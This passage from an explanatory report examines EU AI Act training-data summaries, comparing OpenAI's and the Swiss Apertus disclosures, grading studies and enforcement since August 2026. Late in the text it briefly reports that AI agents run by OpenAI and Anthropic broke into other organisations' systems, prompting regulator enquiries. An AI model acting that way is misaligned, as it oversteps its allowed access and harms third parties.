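OpenAI answers no to the first and yes to the second, and names ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, as examples of the products. The answers seem to conflict, because using ChatGPT consists largely of sending prompts to an AI model. OpenAI probably took "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra itself, which had no public users before its release. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI could not have used her conversations. She learns from the second that OpenAI may have used them, depending on her privacy settings, and where to find those settings, but not whether it did or from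 which years. The Swiss institute answers no to both questions.

Synthetic data are material that an AI model generated for training. The provider must name any model on the market that it used to generate them and link to that model's summary if there is one. If it used a model that is not on the market, it may have to describe that model's training data. Without these rules, a company could avoid disclosing a dataset by training one model on it and then training a second model on the first model's output.

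OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among its sources of synthetic data, without links. A novelist who wants to trace her work would have to find and search the summaries for those earlier models too. OpenAI also mentions "specialized internal and third-party models" without naming them. For Apertus 1.5, the institute ticked "yes" for synthetic data but named no models.

The last category covers anything else, such as scanned books or examples written by paid staff. OpenAI reports hiring experienced professionals to create examples of office work. The Swiss institute reports nothing in this category.

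### Opt-outs and illegal content

In the final part, providers state whether they have signed the Code and describe how they respected rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. OpenAI relies mainly on GPTBot following robots.txt. For public web datasets, it also "takes steps" to apply such signals where they are available, and it uses a US government list of piracy markets to help decide which sites to exclude. The piracy filter is the most relevant fact in the summary for a novelist, but OpenAI does not name the sites it removed.

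A news publisher that blocked GPTBot in 2024 would want to know what happened to the articles OpenAI had already collected, but OpenAI does not explain this. The Swiss institute explains that it removed a website's pages from every earlier crawl back to 2013 if the site had blocked at least one of the common AI crawlers by January 2025. According to Schlag (2026), Apertus's technical lead, honouring opt-outs removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest.

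A publisher can also find the policy's limits in the Swiss answer. The institute used the same list of opted-out sites for Apertus 1.5, whose data run to April 2026. A publisher that opted out in the summer of 2025 therefore can't be sure that its older articles were removed. For some image datasets, the institute removed only sources that were already on its list.

Providers must also describe in general terms how they kept illegal content out of the training data, in particular child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. Filters meant only to improve the model's abilities do not count. OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known illegal ones. The Swiss institute describes its classifier for toxic text and links to the data behind it. For images,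 it mentions only deduplication, format conversion and other common preparation steps, none of which target illegal material.

### Publication, updates and modified models

A provider must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market, on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model. The Swiss institute says its model reached the market on 14 July 2026, and it last updated its summary on 17 July. But CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre that helped to build Apertus, announced the release on 24 July. The dates therefore do not show whether the summary came out on time.

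If a provider keeps training a model on new data that change the summary's content, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that becomes a provider by modifying somebody else's model describes only the data it added and names the original model. A developer releasing several versions of its own model can do much the same, linking to the original summary. One summary can cover several versions only if its content would be identical for all of them, and it must name each version.

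OpenAI states that its disclosures on the types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", though those releases did not exist when it made the statement. If OpenAI trains a later version on a new kind of data, it will have to revise the document, and ChatGPT users will have to check the date at the top to find out which version the document covers.

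## Judging whether the disclosures reach the public

A provider can publish a training-data summary on time that contains nothing useful to a novelist or a news publisher. Dick Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin worked with Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, which funded the project, on a test of whether a summary is useful as well as on time. They split the Commission's template into 242 questions. For instance, the field for the provider's name and contact details became two.

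An evaluator scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unusable, then multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness grade. Questions that don't apply are not scored, so a provider that used no synthetic data loses no points for skipping the follow-up questions about it.

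### The first results

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. They then searched more widely and found four labelled summaries and an unlabelled Microsoft file that resembled the template.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss institutions) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct (SpeakLeash, a Polish open project) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
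| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But Microsoft first released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it has until August 2027 to publish a training-data summary.

Some of the six big developers had published a little about their data in other documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduced three of these descriptions in full. OpenAI's description for GPT-5 was one sentence that listed public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers. Google's list for Gemini 3 Pro was longer and mentioned crawlers, licensed data, user data and synthetic data. Mistral was the most specific about user data, naming the two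 products whose inputs and outputs it had used to train Mistral Large 3. None of the three descriptions named a dataset or website or gave a quantity, although all three companies had signed the Code of Practice.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams can complete the template, well-funded laboratories can too. That is broadly right, though the small teams had an easier job. The Apertus developers reported no licensed data, crawling or user data, so three sections of the template needed little more than the answer "no". A company that uses every kind of source has far more to write and more to lose from disclosing it.

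### How far to trust the scores

One person scored each summary and a second checked the score with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but two people scoring separately would have been a stronger test. The researchers chose the weights themselves. To reward providers that volunteer more, they counted optional fields as required, so a provider can lose marks for omitting something the law does not require. The researchers acknowledge that no rightsholders or regulators took part in validating the method.

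The published overall scores also don't match the paper's description of them as averages of the section scores. Averaging the sections gives SmolLM3 about 70% for usefulness instead of the published 86%, and Bielik about 83% instead of 71%. The researchers probably pooled the weighted points from all the sections, which gives longer sections more influence. Either method is defensible, but they rank the two models in opposite orders.

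The second grade, usefulness, measures only whether people can find and understand the answers. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), an evaluation of one OpenAI summary, gave the section on private data 27% for completeness and 100% for usefulness. Bria also scored very well, but it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little information. A photographer could not learn from Bria's summary which agencies had licensed pictures to the company.

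The grades are reliable enough to separate an A from a D, but the difference between a B+ and a C+ is not a good reason to choose one model over another. A low grade also does not prove that a provider has broken the law.

### From five documents to eighty

When enforcement began in August 2026, the big developers had started to publish. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, reported an average of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By early December the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and judged 46 to be missing. It had graded 64 of the 80, including these:

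| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss institutions) | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
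| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

None of the graded summaries from Google, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or DeepSeek scored above C+ on either measure. Small open projects did much better, as did some commercial firms, including Bria and the Italian company Domyn. NVIDIA's B for transparency suggests that large companies can do better too.

Enforcement has not visibly improved OpenAI's answers. The lab gave the same two grades to OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wrote the last of these a month after the Commission gained the power to fine it.

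Microsoft published 20 of the 80 summaries, including several for models, such as Phi-2, that came out long before August 2025. The rise from 39 to 80 therefore overstates how much more the public can learn about new models.

The lab's judgement that 46 summaries are missing is preliminary, and the law may not require some of them. OpenAI has a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it may not need a separate one if Sol is a modified version of Luna. Fourteen of the 46 are for Google models, and Google tends to cover a whole family of models in one document. The list may also be too short, because it includes no models from Alibaba or Moonshot, two Chinese developers whose recent releases the lab had mentioned in August.

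Signing the Code is a poor guide to whether a company has published a training-data summary. IBM, WRITER, ServiceNow and Almawave have signed the whole Code but appear only on the list of missing summaries. Meta and DeepSeek have published summaries without signing any part of it.

### The same faults again

The lab's first complaint is that the summaries are very hard to find. Its researchers came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident, and OpenAI links to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act. The AI Office could easily fix this by hosting every summary on one central portal, as Blankvoort and colleagues suggest.

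The summaries that readers can find usually leave out the most valuable part, the names of the websites the provider crawled. As of August, the lab had found no provider that named them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary listed no domains, so readers could not use it to check the allegation. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not specify which dated versions they took, and Mistral did not name its crawler. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

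Some answers are also worded too vaguely for a rightsholder to act on, even though they complete the form and a lawyer can defend them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter out illegal content, which would be true even if it had used none of them. Anthropic gave a date up to which "some data" had been collected, so readers have to guess about the rest.

### Is the template to blame?

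Open Future, a European think tank that had drafted its own version of the template, thinks the Commission weakened that version. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future credits the Commission with keeping its draft's categories of data source and covering every stage of training. It mainly objects that the Commission replaced exact figures for the size and composition of datasets with broad ranges.

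The Commission has a good legal reply, because Recital 107 does not call for technical detail. Exact sizes would also matter more to researchers than to a novelist who wants to know whether her books were used. Most of the low marks come from fields that companies filled in vaguely, and a stricter template would not help much if they did the same with it. The criticism is stronger for items such as licensors and smaller public datasets, where even a perfect answer would be uninformative.

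Companies worry that the summaries will reveal trade secrets. Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of Open Future answer that complete summaries would reveal nothing of competitive value, because the major developers all train their core models on much the same public data. They expect the lists of top domains to be nearly identical. This guess is plausible, but nobody can check it until at least two large developers publish their lists. The argument also applies mainly to web data. Licensing deals and examples written by paid experts may differ widely between companies, which is a reason for the template's lighter treatment of private data but not for leaving out the domains.

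xAI has made the trade-secret argument in court, against a similar Californian law on training data. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026 and xAI is appealing, according to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. The case turns on the US constitution, so it doesn't settle how much the AI Act protects.

Fear of lawsuits probably explains the vagueness better. A company that names its sources helps the people who might sue it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may rationally prefer the penalty for poor disclosure to the larger risk of a copyright or privacy case. In California the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. The EU's far larger fines change that calculation only if companies believe the Commission will impose them.

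Some gaps have more innocent causes. Older models have a later deadline, and the lab left them out of its August count of missing summaries. The scope of the list of top domains also caused confusion, as MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported. In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements. That answer was reasonable six months after the template appeared, but it would not be now. When Euractiv asked in August whether the Commission had contacted them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply.

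### Would a complete summary be enough?

Shen and colleagues doubt that it would, though one of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code's transparency chapter. They distinguish between describing a dataset and giving access to it. A rightsholder who wants to know whether a developer used her work needs at least what they call membership access, the ability to submit a text and learn whether the dataset includes it. The EU and California summaries provide only descriptions.

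A novelist also can't reliably tell from a model's output whether it was trained on her novel. A model may have learned from the novel without ever reproducing a passage, and it can sometimes produce, word for word, a passage that was not in its training data. Even if the developer answered "yes" or "no", someone with access to the data would need to check the answer.

The publisher Like Company is suing Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot, in what Kluwer Copyright Blog calls the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's top court. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court before it rules, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles, so he considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The dispute began before any training-data summary was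 due, and he had a second ground for the same conclusion, so a list of domains would not have made those questions admissible. But such a list is the kind of evidence that publishers in Like Company's position lack.

Shen and colleagues also draw a warning from American food labels, a popular model for AI disclosure. In 1994, US regulators sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, but they later stopped checking labels this way. The EU is better placed than California because one office has clear responsibility and can impose large fines. But a regulator that only checks whether every box contains text would repeat the American mistake.

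Orr objects that knowing what is in a dataset does not explain why a company put it there, and that those reasons determine whose language and interests the model reflects. Developers don't publish how their crawlers select pages, and research has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Orr calls current disclosures "transparency theater", borrowing the phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

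Orr's point matters more to a researcher studying bias than to a rightsholder, who would already benefit greatly from a plain list of domains. The Model Documentation Form covers some of these reasons, but only the authorities see the answers.

### The file that stays with the regulator

That division is open to criticism because the public gets the least informative of the documents. A fair defence is that confidentiality lets providers be more candid. Shen and colleagues give this defence some support, because they conclude that regulators may need access to the data to verify what companies disclose.

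Providers may not be candid even when their disclosures are confidential. After agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, the AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Those documents concerned safety, not training data, but providers have much the same incentive to withhold information about either.

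A regulator also needs to know what to ask. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little, because they largely decide which of their judgements are worth explaining. Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where a company has to make such a judgement. The proposal is about safety decisions, but it would suit training data too. A company could tell the public that it had chosen between honouring opt-outs only in future crawls and also removing pages it had already collected, without revealing anything a competitor could copy.

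### Enforcement since August 2026

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal demands, titled "Simple request for information". They were less simple than the title suggests, according to Mätzler. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release.

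The separate copyright questions, whose recipients included developers without a summary, matter more here. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another before it moves to a fine. None of this yet tests the quality of published summaries, and a developer with a D+ may not have been asked about its summary.

Besides its channel for downstream providers, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The AI Act does not give individuals an explicit right to sue, so complaining is probably the best option for a novelist who finds a summary too vague. The whistleblower tool may prove more important, because an employee who worked on the training data can tell whether a summary is false, whereas outsiders can see only that it is incomplete.

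Safety has taken up most of the attention since then. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, had reported in July that the Office would probably start there. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the enquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents. The topics Virkkunen listed then match those of the August requests so closely that the enquiries are probably those same requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

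In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk also reported that civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament had urged the Commission in an open letter to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market, and to build the capacity to verify what providers declare. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no infringement finding or fine over a training-data summary.
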